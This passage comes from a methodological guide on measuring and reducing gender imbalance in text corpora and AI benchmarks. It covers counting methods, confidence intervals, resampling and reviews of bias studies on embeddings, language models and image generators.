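| Swapping with checks by a language model | 0.080 | 1.4 |

Both kinds of swapping came closer to parity than neutral rewriting did, but neither reached it. The simple method swapped eligible sentences with a probability of one half. The method with checks estimated how many sentences to change, but it skipped any with signs of a political or historical subject and rejected swaps that a language model judged ungrammatical or false.

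A human judge examined 100 sentences for each method and approved 77% of the decisions made with checks, compared with 40% of those made without. The difference is large, though these percentages are rough estimates because they come from one judge and only 100 sentences per method.

Swapping is riskier than neutral rewriting for text about real people, because calling a male minister "she" is false, while calling him "they" is only vague. Combining the methods would reduce the number of swaps needed. In the invented corpus, neutralising 80% of both genders' mentions leaves 600 male and 200 female mentions, so 200 swaps would then bring parity. A team could choose those swaps from sentences about fictional or unidentified people, where a swap is less likely to make the text false.

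## Showing that the imbalance has fallen

A team that has neutralised a corpus will usually want to say that it now mentions men and women more equally. One ratio from before and one from after are weak support for this, because the result may depend on the word list, the measure or a few unusual documents. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) notes that there is no standard for the evidence a bias measure needs, and that papers justify their measures with a mixture of intuition, theory and experiment. For counts before and after rewriting, a sceptic would probably accept this test:

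1. Before rewriting, choose the counter, the measure and the reference distribution, and write them down.
2. Count mentions in the original and rewritten versions of the same documents.
3. Repeat both counts with a held-out counter, which is one built without the word list that guided the rewriting.
4. Have people read a sample of both versions and record the gendered mentions that the program missed and the words it changed wrongly.
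5. Resample whole documents to get a confidence interval for the change.
6. Publish the male, female and neutral counts as well as the summary figure.

The recount of Small Heap by Görge and colleagues, in which the male-to-female ratio fell from 2.5 to about 1.8, meets the second condition. It also partly meets the third, because their word list included kinship words and titles that the rewriter left unchanged.

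### Fixing the measure in advance

Take the program that replaces 95% of the pronouns and job titles in the invented corpus and leaves all other words alone. It reduces 3,000 male and 1,000 female mentions to 910 and 392, and raises the neutral ones from 4,000 to 6,698. Five measures of this one result disagree widely:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap per million words | 2,000 | 518 | −74% |
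| Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal shares | 0.131 | 0.081 | −38% |
| Male-to-female ratio | 3.0 | 2.3 | −23% |
| Total variation distance, two groups | 0.25 | 0.20 | −20% |
| Total variation distance, three groups | 0.21 | 0.50 | +142% |

A team that picked its measure after seeing these figures could report a fall of 74% or 20%, and a hostile reviewer could report a rise of 142%. The result also depends on the reference. If the corpus were about US chief executives, 33% of whom are women, the two-group distance from that reference would fall from 0.08 to 0.03, which looks close to perfect.

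The female share of gendered mentions is a good main measure because, unlike total variation distance, it shows which group is mentioned less. The distance also cannot fall below zero, so random variation always looks like imbalance. If a source mentions men and women equally, samples of 55 gendered mentions will average a distance of about 0.05 from equal shares, compared with about 0.005 for samples of 5,500. Neutral rewriting leaves far fewer gendered mentions, so this effect inflates the distance more for the rewritten text than for the original.

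A team that settles on its counter in advance can still improve its rewriting program. Most teams will look at early output, notice words that the program missed and add them. They can do this on practice documents, and not look at the documents for the final count until the program is finished.

### Counting with the rewriter's own list

The easiest way to count gendered words after rewriting is to reuse the list that told the program what to replace. This is circular. Any word missing from the list stays in the text and also stays out of the count, so the result shows little more than that the program ran. Here is the same invented rewrite, counted three ways:

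| Words counted | Male | Female | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the program's own (pronouns, job titles) | 2,200 → 110 | 640 → 32 | 3.4 → 3.4 |
| Only the others (kinship words, titles of address, names) | 800 → 800 | 360 → 360 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| All | 3,000 → 910 | 1,000 → 392 | 3.0 → 2.3 |

Counting only the words on its own list, the program has removed 95% of gendered words, but the true figure is 67%. This circular count also fails to show the program's one real success, the fall in the ratio. That fall comes from the difference between the two groups of words, so only the full count shows it. A held-out counter should therefore be broad, because one that excluded every word on the program's list would find no change.

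Research on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent how a text uses each word, shows that circular testing can have a large effect. *OSCaR* (2020) tested several ways of removing gender from embeddings. The simplest uses "he" and "she" to find a gender direction and removes that direction from every word's embedding. The paper then scored how much male-versus-female information was left, using different test words.

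| Test words | Score before | Score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" | 1.845 | 0.385 | 79% |
| 59 male and 59 female words | 1.856 | 1.207 | 35% |
| 700 male and 700 female names | 1.874 | 1.389 | 26% |

The removal looks more than twice as thorough when it is tested on the words that guided it. The researchers wanted a high score in this test, to keep legitimate information about gender, but the comparison between rows holds either way. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) makes a related objection to two earlier methods, whose good results relied on their own definition of bias. After those methods were applied, most words that had leaned towards the same gender were still close together in the embeddings.

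Several existing word lists could serve as held-out counters for English. The one in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* has 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms, including titles of address and words for family and royalty. The person-noun list by Muller and colleagues would be a poor choice on its own for checking the NeuTral Rewriter, because the program leaves most of the listed words unchanged.

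Any useful English counter has to include "he" and "she", which the rewriter also replaces. Publishing separate counts for pronouns, job titles, kinship words, titles of address and names lets readers see how much of a result comes from the words the two tools share. The measurement can still be circular when a language model rewrites without a word list, if the same model also does the counting, because it may miss the same words both times.

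### "Bad Seeds" and the choice of word list

A held-out list can also be flawed. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Researchers use these lists, called "seeds", to define a concept such as "female" or "unpleasant". Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research. Others took theirs from psychology, census data, dictionaries or crowd workers, and some did not explain their choice.

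To see how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on 197,000 reviews of romances and 136,000 reviews of history and biography, and measured how close six published "female" lists came to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romance but widely varying ones for history and biography. The genres did not differ significantly with some lists and differed by a large amount with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper's list they used.

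The six lists were meant to represent the same concept, but one contained words such as "lady", "nun" and "businesswoman", while another contained jobs such as "nanny" and "librarians", which do not mark gender. A list for domestic work in the same collection included "mom" and "mum", so any researchers who used it to test whether a text links women with housework would find a link that came from the list itself.

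Antoniak and Mimno studied associations in embeddings, which are more sensitive to word choice than simple counts. But counts also vary a good deal, as the pronoun and noun counts for English Common Crawl show. The two researchers advise tracing where a list came from, reading it, comparing its results with those of other lists, and publishing it in full, and this advice applies well to counts too. They had trouble getting full lists themselves, because some existed only in code, some papers' sources contradicted each other, and they could not find the full version of one list.

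### Having people read a sample

Two counters can miss the same words, such as misspellings, so people need to read some of the text. The sample should include sentences in which neither counter found a gendered word, because that is where missed mentions will be. Readers label every mention in both versions as male, female or neutral, and note any change that damaged the meaning, such as an altered quotation or film title. If two people label some of the same sentences, the team can report how often they disagreed.

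The team should report errors separately for male and female mentions, and can use them to correct the counts. Suppose readers find that the main counter catches 95% of the male mentions left in the rewritten corpus but only 90% of the female ones. Correcting for the missed mentions raises the counts from 910 and 392 to about 958 and 436, and lowers the male-to-female ratio from 2.3 to 2.2.

A counter that is 95% accurate on ordinary text may do noticeably worse on rewritten text, so it is worth checking on both. Rewriting removes most pronouns, which are easy to count, and leaves harder cases such as unusual job titles, ambiguous names and words like "prior".

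A small sample cannot show that errors are rare. If readers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen sentences, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean 100,000 sentences with errors in a corpus of ten million sentences.

### How many mentions a ratio needs

Derner and colleagues published the word counts behind their English ratios, which makes it possible to calculate rough confidence intervals for them. For m male and f female mentions, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately:

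> √(1/m + 1/f)

One of the two Europarl samples has 32 male mentions and 23 female ones. The ratio is 1.39, and its logarithm is 0.33 with a standard error of 0.27. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 2.4 for the ratio. The table shows the same calculation for one sample from each collection.

| Sample of 1,000 sentences | Male | Female | Ratio | Rough 95% interval |
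|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 16 | 15 | 1.07 | 0.5 to 2.2 |
| Europarl | 32 | 23 | 1.39 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Global Voices | 136 | 95 | 1.43 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| WMT-News | 200 | 65 | 3.08 | 2.3 to 4.1 |

The WMT-News sample clearly mentions men more often than women. The Europarl interval includes parity, so that sample alone does not show that the English debates mention men more often. Global Voices has almost the same ratio as Europarl, but its interval excludes parity because its sample has four times as many gendered words.

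Each of the four samples has 1,000 sentences, a size Derner and colleagues chose with a formula for estimating a proportion of sentences. A sample that size can estimate a figure like "40% of sentences contain a question" to within about three percentage points. Because the male-to-female ratio compares word counts, its precision depends instead on how many gendered words the counter finds, which ranges from 31 to 265 in these samples. Estimating the Europarl ratio to within about 10% either way would take about 1,700 gendered words, or roughly 29,000 sentences.

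They were also reassured that their two samples of each collection gave similar results. The Europarl ratios were 1.39 and 1.46, but two samples of this size would typically differ by about a third, so the close agreement is partly luck. Pooling the two samples gives an interval of 0.99 to 2.06, which still just includes parity. Their main finding, about Spanish, is much more secure. The Spanish version of the first Europarl sample has 677 words for people and a ratio of 3.98, with an interval of 3.3 to 4.8.

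Muller and colleagues treated a gap between masculine and feminine nouns as real only if it was more than two standard errors. However, their table appears to give the gaps as percentages and the standard errors as proportions, which makes the errors look a hundred times too small. In the English part of NTREX, the gap is 0.037% of words and the standard error is about 0.03%, so the gap is less than two standard errors, but they still list English as leaning masculine. Their total of 30 such languages out of 45 is therefore probably too high.

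### Resampling whole documents

The intervals for Derner and colleagues' samples assume that mentions are independent. This is badly wrong for whole documents, because a text that has used "he" once will probably use it again. If the 55 mentions in the Europarl sample had come from whole speeches, in runs of four words of the same gender, the standard error would double and the interval would widen from 0.8–2.4 to 0.5–4.1.

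Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, explains that the usual tests for comparing word frequencies between two corpora treat words as if they were drawn one at a time, whereas corpora are built from whole texts. If a word is concentrated in a few documents, adding or removing one of them changes its frequency a lot, and these tests find "significant" differences that are due to chance. A stricter significance threshold does not solve this, because the size of the problem varies from word to word.

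Mildenberger's solution is to shuffle documents between the two corpora many times and count how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. This suits two separate sets of documents, such as parliamentary debates from different decades. It is less suitable for an original and its rewrite, because it would test whether the two versions differ at all, which is already known.

A bootstrap is more useful here because it gives an interval for the size of the change. *Change-point analysis of textual data* (Milošević and Perovic, 2026) describes a bootstrap for detecting changes in word use over time. The method draws whole documents at random with replacement, keeping each document's word counts and length. In the paper's simulations, this gave more reliable error rates when word use varied between documents.

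For a rewritten corpus, each draw should bring along both versions of the document. This invented corpus has only four:

| Document | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Match report | 60 → 11 | 10 → 3 |
| Obituary | 10 → 3 | 40 → 11 |
| Council minutes | 40 → 9 | 20 → 6 |
| Short story | 40 → 8 | 10 → 4 |

The program draws four documents, adds up their counts, calculates the ratio before and after rewriting, and divides one by the other. It then repeats this several thousand times. Some documents will appear twice in a draw and others not at all:

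| Draw | Ratio before | Ratio after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document once | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| Match report twice, no obituary | 4.00 | 2.44 | 0.61 |
| Obituary twice, no match report | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The ratios before and after rewriting rise and fall together across draws, so the last column varies much less than either ratio. The middle 95% of its values, over all the draws, is the confidence interval for the change. Separate intervals for the two ratios would overlap widely, and a reader might conclude from them that nothing had changed. The same procedure works for the difference in female share.

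A real corpus needs hundreds of documents for resampling to be reliable. If the corpus mixes types of text, as Small Heap does, the program should resample each type separately so that every draw has the same mixture.

A team that has counted its entire corpus has no sampling error if its claim is only about that corpus. But readers usually want to know whether the program would have a similar effect on other documents of the same kind, and the interval matters for that broader claim.

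### Smaller is not the same as balanced

Showing that imbalance has fallen takes different evidence from showing that a text is balanced. The first requires a confidence interval for the change that excludes zero (or 1, if the change is a ratio of ratios). Small Heap has hundreds of thousands of mentions, clearly a large enough sample for this, but its ratio of about 1.8 is far from balanced.

The absence of a significant difference between male and female mentions does not show that they are balanced, though people often read it that way. This reading is especially misleading after neutral rewriting. Suppose a text has 300 male and 100 female mentions, and a program replaces 96% of each with neutral wording, leaving 12 and 4. The ratio is still 3, but its approximate 95% interval has widened from 2.4–3.8 to 0.97–9.3. The difference is no longer significant, only because so few mentions remain.

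To show balance, a team has to say in advance how close to parity is close enough. It might decide that a female share between 45% and 55% counts as balanced. An equivalence test then asks whether the data rule out shares beyond those limits. In practice, the team calculates a 90% confidence interval and claims balance only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. (The figure is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each limit, at the 5% level.)

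Passing this test takes far more data than the CCAligned sample provides. The sample has 16 male and 15 female mentions, a female share of 48%, and Derner and colleagues describe its ratio as near parity. But the 90% interval runs from about 34% to 63%, far outside the margin. Even if the true share were exactly half, a team would need about 850 independent gendered mentions for an 80% chance of passing, which would take about 28,000 sentences of CCAligned. If a program had first removed 90% of the gendered words, the team would need ten times as many sentences.

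The margin has no correct width. A narrow margin makes the claim stronger but requires more text. A team that sets the margin after seeing the interval can make almost any text pass.

### A before-and-after study of generated stories

Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, used a before-and-after design with total variation distance. They studied prompts and not rewriting, but their study has several features worth copying. Three language models wrote 24 short stories about workers in each of 25 occupational groups, under three conditions:

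- The plain prompt asked only that each character have a gender and an ethnicity.
- The direct request also asked for an equal and balanced mixture.
- The full method asked for balance and added the model's own explanation of why its earlier stories had been unbalanced.

The experiment produced 5,400 stories. The middle condition separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of asking for balance alone. A language model extracted each main character's stated gender and ethnicity, and the researchers checked 1,500 samples by hand. They compared the results with an equal split of 50% for each gender and 25% for each of four ethnic groups.

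For ethnicity, GPT-4 Turbo's distance from equal shares fell from 23.5% to 20.3%. The paper reports gender as shares:

| Model | Female share: plain, request, full method | Occupations with exactly 12 women and 12 men |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.5%, 51.8%, 50.2% | 44%, 64%, 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.5%, 50.3%, 50.3% | 32%, 84%, 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51.5%, 52.9%, 53.8% | 40%, 44%, 32% |

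The full method helped Claude, but for Llama the direct request produced more evenly split occupations. GPT-4 Turbo's gender balance got worse, with its distance from equal shares rising from about 0.015 to 0.038. Reporting only ethnicity for this model would have hidden that change.

The overall shares can also hide imbalances within occupations, because those favoring women and those favoring men cancel out. Under the plain prompt, Llama's characters were 51.5% female, but women outnumbered men in 40% of occupations and men outnumbered women in 28%. Counting only exactly even occupations can overstate the imbalance, since a fair coin tossed 24 times gives 12 heads only 16% of the time. The plain prompt produced even splits in the remaining 32% of occupations, which is more than chance would produce.

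Dimgba and colleagues found that shares varied by up to about four percentage points when they repeated the same prompt. The changes in overall female share and GPT-4 Turbo's 3.2-point improvement on ethnicity are all smaller than that, so these figures need confidence intervals. The researchers ran a significance test on eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, and found that the full method brought the shares closer to the target than the direct request did. For Llama, all eight shares moved closer to the target. But the test assumes that the eight shares are independent, when in fact they add up to 100%, so a rise in one forces a fall in another. Resampling the 25 occupations would have avoided this problem.

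### A specimen results table

The table below shows how a team could report the invented rewrite. The held-out counter's figures and all the intervals are also invented. Both counters support the claim that the female share rose, since neither interval for the change includes zero, but neither counter supports a claim of balance.

| Result | Main counter | Held-out counter |
|---|---|---|
| Male mentions | 3,000 → 910 | 3,150 → 1,010 |
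| Female mentions | 1,000 → 392 | 1,080 → 450 |
| Neutral mentions | 4,000 → 6,698 | 4,300 → 7,070 |
| Male-to-female ratio | 3.0 → 2.3 | 2.9 → 2.2 |
| Female share of gendered mentions | 25.0% → 30.1% | 25.5% → 30.8% |
| Change in female share (95% interval) | +5.1 points (2.1 to 8.1) | +5.3 points (2.4 to 8.2) |
| Female share after rewriting (90% interval) | 27% to 33% | 28% to 34% |
| Inside the balance margin of 45% to 55%? | No | No |

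Below the table, the team would report what its readers found. For example, the program might have missed 5% of male and 5% of female pronouns and job titles in the sample, and changed the meaning of 3% of the sentences it rewrote.

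## Neutralising evaluation text

Neutralising evaluation text changes what a test can measure but not the model itself, whereas neutralising training text can change how the model behaves. Neutral test prompts are sometimes useful, for example to see which gender appears in a model's output when the prompt mentions only "a person". But to compare how well a model handles men and women, researchers need to know which test items are about each, and neutral rewriting removes that information unless somebody has kept a record of it.

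### Whom benchmarks mention

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for testing models, mostly mention men. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) read the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and analysed the data of 20. None of the 30 papers listed better representation of social groups as a reason for creating the benchmark. Kraft and colleagues looked up the people in each question in Wikidata, a public database that records gender, whereas Muller and colleagues had counted nouns in the translation tests FLORES and NTREX. Men clearly outnumbered women in all the benchmarks based on Wikipedia. WinoGrande and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense, came closest to balance.

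An older audit, *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (2021), gives figures for four datasets. The shares below are of questions about people in each development set, the data researchers use to check a model while building it. They can total more than 100% because a question may involve both a man and a woman.

| Dataset | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
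| Natural Questions (web searches) | 76% | 28% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 83% | 20% |
| Quizbowl (academic quizzes) | 92% | 10% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia articles) | 95% | 5% |

Neutral rewriting would do little for these datasets, because a question about Napoleon is still about a man after "he" becomes "they". Adding questions about women would help more.

The CommonsenseQA benchmark mostly concerns unnamed people, so rewriting could neutralise much of it. Kraft and colleagues found 179 questions with "he", "man" or "his" and only 49 with "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Gender is usually irrelevant to the answer, as in "He was working hard on his sculpture, what was he practicing?" But rewriting can make a question harder to read. "After she finished washing clothes, what did the woman do with them?" would become "After they finished washing clothes, what did the person do with them?", where "they"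 refers to the person and "them" to the clothes. If a model did worse on the new version, the harder wording might be the cause.

### Neutral prompts as tests

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial image generators, GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, in the latest versions available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "an individual", "a person" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". The two generators each produced 400 images per prompt, making 3,200 in all, and face-analysis software classified every subject as a man or a woman. The table gives the percentage of men.

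| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| an individual | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| a person | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| someone | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 70.6 | 6.3 |

The two generators are skewed in opposite directions, so pooling their images hides most of the imbalance. The total variation distance from equal shares is 0.21 for GPT and 0.44 for Gemini, but only 0.12 for all 3,200 images together. The software also had only two categories, so it counted any androgynous face as a man or a woman.

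The differences between near-synonyms matter most for neutral rewriting. If a team changed "a man" to "a person" in its prompts, GPT would draw men about 64% of the time, compared with 92% for "an individual". With 400 images per prompt, chance accounts for only about five percentage points either way. A test of a model's default gender should therefore use several neutral wordings and report each one separately.

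Neutral prompts also can't show whether a model will draw a woman when a user asks for one. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains three versions of each scene: neutral, with a stereotypical attribute, and with the opposite attribute. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt specified a woman. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite.

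These figures cover eleven kinds of bias, and only about a fifth of the scenes concern gender. Dai and colleagues also chose these 1,831 scenes from 4,705 because Qwen-Image's neutral images leaned towards the stereotype, so the benchmark overstates how often that happens in general. The newer GPT Image 2 also showed this leaning, with a slightly higher stereotype score than Qwen-Image on the same neutral prompts.

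*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) asked ten language models for story openings about characters in 106 jobs, with 75 stories per job from each model. The study classified characters by name, partly because some stories were in the first person and never called the main character "he" or "she". *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) reports that women were over-represented across occupations. But the result depends on the kind of character. In *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, 95% of the protagonists that models gave a gender were masculine.

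Bolzoni and Capraro asked ten recent models to imagine the writer of a childish sentence such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" They used 20 stereotypically feminine sentences and 20 stereotypically masculine ones, ten times each. As a check, three sentences of each kind stated the writer's gender. The table shows five of the models and counts each non-binary answer as half a girl and half a boy. The last column is calculated from the other two.

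| Model | Masculine sentences attributed to girls | Feminine sentences attributed to boys | Girls among all writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 39% | 16% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 10% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0% | 25% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 31% | 35% |

The outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had equal numbers of girls and boys but followed the stereotype about nine times in ten, which counting genders alone would not have shown.

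Search engines need a different design because they rank existing documents. *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2023) contains 118 neutral search queries on subjects such as careers, child care and appearance. Each query has one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document has a male, a female and a neutral version, for a total of 708 versions. For the query "how to become ceo", the relevant document is about what enables "some men", "some women" or "some people" to become CEOs. If a search engine consistently ranks the male version above the female one, gender must be the reason, because the texts are otherwise the same.

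Comparisons with the neutral version are less reliable because some queries contain the word "parental", which also appears in neutral documents where the gendered versions have "paternal" or "maternal". A search engine that only matches words would rank the neutral version higher for those queries.

### Sentences without gendered associations

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested whether models prefer one gender even when the rest of a sentence gives no hint. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". To find words that hint at gender, they calculated a score for each word *w* from the Pile, a large collection of training text:

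> δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. In the strictest version of the test, every word in a sentence had to score between −0.65 and 0.65. This filter cut WinoBias from 1,586 items to 409, and Winogender, a similar test, from 240 to 107.

Belem and colleagues called a model fair on a pair of sentences if it assigned neither one more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models they tested, including Llama 2 and Mistral, were fair on only 9% to 41% of pairs. Filtering out the suggestive words made little difference, and they concluded that such words are not the only source of bias.

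A weakness of the test is that it picks up representation imbalance in the training text as well as other kinds of bias, because PMI adjusts for how common each pronoun is. A word scores zero if it appears near "he" and "she" in the same ratio as the two pronouns have in the whole collection. If "he" were 2.5 times as common as "she", a model that reproduced its training text perfectly would assign the "he" sentence about 2.5 times the probability of the "she" sentence, and would fail on every pair. Imbalance can't explain all the results, though. The models assigned higher probability to "he" in the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences, but several assigned higher probability to "she" in sentences that Belem and colleagues had generated for the study.

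Later work found that context strongly affects such tests. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), nine models guessed the gender of a person in a short scene. Mentioning something that people associate with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, even when it had nothing to do with that person. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) had models fill in a masculine or feminine pronoun in sentences about people with various jobs. Putting a sentence with a gendered pronoun first changed the probabilities of the two choices in every model. A model that seems balanced on isolated neutral sentences may therefore behave differently in a longer text.

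### Rebalancing a benchmark

Some researchers have kept the gendered words in a benchmark and balanced them. In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) found that existing coreference resolution datasets and programs favoured men. They built GAP, a set of 8,908 pronoun-name pairs from real text, with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Each passage has two names of the same gender, so the pronoun's gender doesn't show which name it refers to. The best program they tried scored 66.9% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

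Neutralising GAP would make some of its pronouns more ambiguous. In the invented sentence "Maria met Elena after she left the court", "she" refers to one of the two women, but if "she" is changed to "they", the pronoun could also refer to both. Neutralising would also make it impossible to compare scores for "he" and "she", which is the purpose of the dataset.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, compare GAP's pronouns with those in Wikipedia biographies, which they put at 25% female and 75% male. They report a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 3.849. This can't be right, because the largest possible divergence from that reference, for a dataset with only female pronouns, is ln 4 (about 1.39), or 2 with logarithms to base 2.

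The survey's own shares give much smaller figures. It reports totals of 42.8% female and 48.5% male, which leave 8.7% unaccounted for. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they give a divergence of 0.11. But the percentages it lists for individual pronouns add up to 50.1% female and 49.9% male, which matches GAP's design and gives:

> 0.501 × ln(0.501 ÷ 0.25) + 0.499 × ln(0.499 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.145

Zhang and colleagues call this divergence "representativeness bias", but here it measures how far GAP departs from an imbalanced source. GAP's divergence from equal shares is practically zero.

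Rebalancing can also make different tests agree more closely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both measure whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences, but Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, found that the two tests' scores for the same models correlated only weakly (0.325). They corrected faulty items and edited the rest so that only the gendered words differed within each pair, as in "Her mother was very nurturing" and "Her father was very nurturing". With the models unchanged, this raised the correlation to 0.447, and balancing the kinds of stereotype in each test, such as personality traits and behaviour, raised it to 0.667.

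### Neutral captions as search queries

The work on COCO photographs shows what a neutralised test still needs from the original. Smith and colleagues used the neutralised captions as search queries and measured whether the results showed more men or more women. They could do this only because they had already labelled each image as male or female from its original captions. For each query, the measure takes the top results and calculates:

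> (male images − female images) ÷ (male images + female images)

They compared CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, with two programs that can't be biased about gender. One picked results at random, and the other matched words in the neutral captions. For the top ten results, the bias score was 0.23 for CLIP, 0.24 for word matching and 0.40 for random choice. Random choice looked the most biased because the test set has 1,275 male images and 539 female ones, so a random selection should score about (1,275 − 539) ÷ (1,275 + 539), or 0.41.

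Using equal numbers of male and female images brought all three scores close to zero. But on another measure, which doesn't let male and female leanings cancel out, CLIP and word matching still scored almost the same, well above random choice. Men are over-represented in the sports photographs and women in the kitchen ones, so even a search that ignores gender returns more of one or the other.

The neutral captions contain the same clues, so a classifier trained on them could still predict the gender label. Given one male and one female image, it would tell which was which 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To solve this, Smith and colleagues edited the photographs so that each scene had one version with a man and one with a woman.

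### When a prompt looks like a gender test

Neutralising a prompt can also affect the result by making the test's purpose less obvious. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six open models, all released by 2024, on prompts about people's physical attributes, such as long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an explicit instruction. In one of their four tasks, "the word that immediately comes to mind" became "the gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind".

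Gao and Kreiss then compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", including related forms such as "him" and "their". For most models, mentioning gender changed this distribution by a total variation distance of around 0.6. Across the models, prompts that looked more like a gender test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied. Making gender more prominent in two published bias tests shifted the scores and sometimes reversed their direction.

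Part of this effect may be compliance, since asking for a gendered pronoun is different from asking for any word. Gao and Kreiss also point out that models needn't be aware of being tested. Models may just have learned that text about gender contains more neutral pronouns. In either case, removing the word "gender" or a list of pronouns from a test prompt could make a model use "he" more often, and a team might mistake this for a change in the model.

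### Keeping the original test

A misleading result is most likely when a team neutralises both its training text and its test. WinoBias includes the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and a version with "she". Suppose a model correctly links the pronoun to the physician in 90% of such sentences with "he" but only 70% of those with "she", a gap of 20 percentage points. A neutral rewrite gives both versions the same wording, "because they were overwhelmed with clients", so any model that answers consistently will have a gap of zero.

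Now suppose the team trains another model on neutralised text, and it handles "he" and "she" exactly as the old one did:

| Training text | Gap on the original test | Gap on the neutral test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 points | 0 |
| Neutralised | 20 points | 0 |

The old and new models behave identically, but if the team tests the old one on the original sentences and the new one on the neutral sentences, it will report that the gap fell from 20 points to zero, a drop due entirely to the change of test. WinoBias+, the neutral version of WinoBias, is useful for testing rewriting programs but can't measure this gap.

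A team should therefore keep the original test and run both models on both versions. It should also store the original gender of each item separately, so it can still report results for men and women on the neutral version. Winogender already has a suitable layout, with 240 sentences each for "he", "she" and "they", so a team can see how well a model handles "they" and still compare "he" with "she".

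Evaluators should also check that each neutral item still has exactly one correct answer. If an item doesn't, they should exclude it from both versions so that the two scores cover the same questions.

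## Testing models trained on neutralised text

Teams usually rewrite training text to change the model trained on it. To show that the rewriting caused a change, a team needs to compare that model with one given the same training on the original text. Otherwise, the extra training alone might explain the result. The team also needs a measure that fits its claim. Most of the experiments below measured stereotyped associations rather than how often a model mentions men and women.

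The experiments on neutralised text used models from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are of historical interest. The work on newer models concerns gender swapping and later stages of training.

### Word embeddings trained from scratch

Bartl and Leavy trained one set of word embeddings on their original 250-million-word corpus and another on the neutralised version. They used Word2Vec for both, so the first set is a proper control.

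Their main measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). One version asks whether male names are closer to career words, and female names to family words. For each name *w*, it calculates:

> s(w) = average similarity of w to the career words − average similarity of w to the family words

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way. The test statistic is the sum of s(w) over the male names minus the sum over the female names, so zero means no difference. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average s(w), divided by the standard deviation of s(w) over all the names. The maximum effect size is about 2.

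| Groups compared | Statistic, original text | Statistic, neutralised | Effect size, original text | Effect size, neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names: career, family | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Maths and arts: male, female | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
| Science and arts: male, female | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Typically male and female jobs: male, female | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
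| Computer science and childcare: male, female | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 1.18 |
| Flowers and insects: pleasant, unpleasant | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 1.44 |
| Instruments and weapons: pleasant, unpleasant | 2.97 | 2.81 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The statistic fell by between 5% and 22% in all five gender tests, and Bartl and Leavy conclude that neutral text reduces stereotyping. But it also fell, by 7% and 5%, in the two tests unrelated to gender, so the 5% fall for science and arts is weak evidence for their conclusion. The falls for names, jobs and childcare are about three times as large and more convincing, although the paper reports only one model of each kind.

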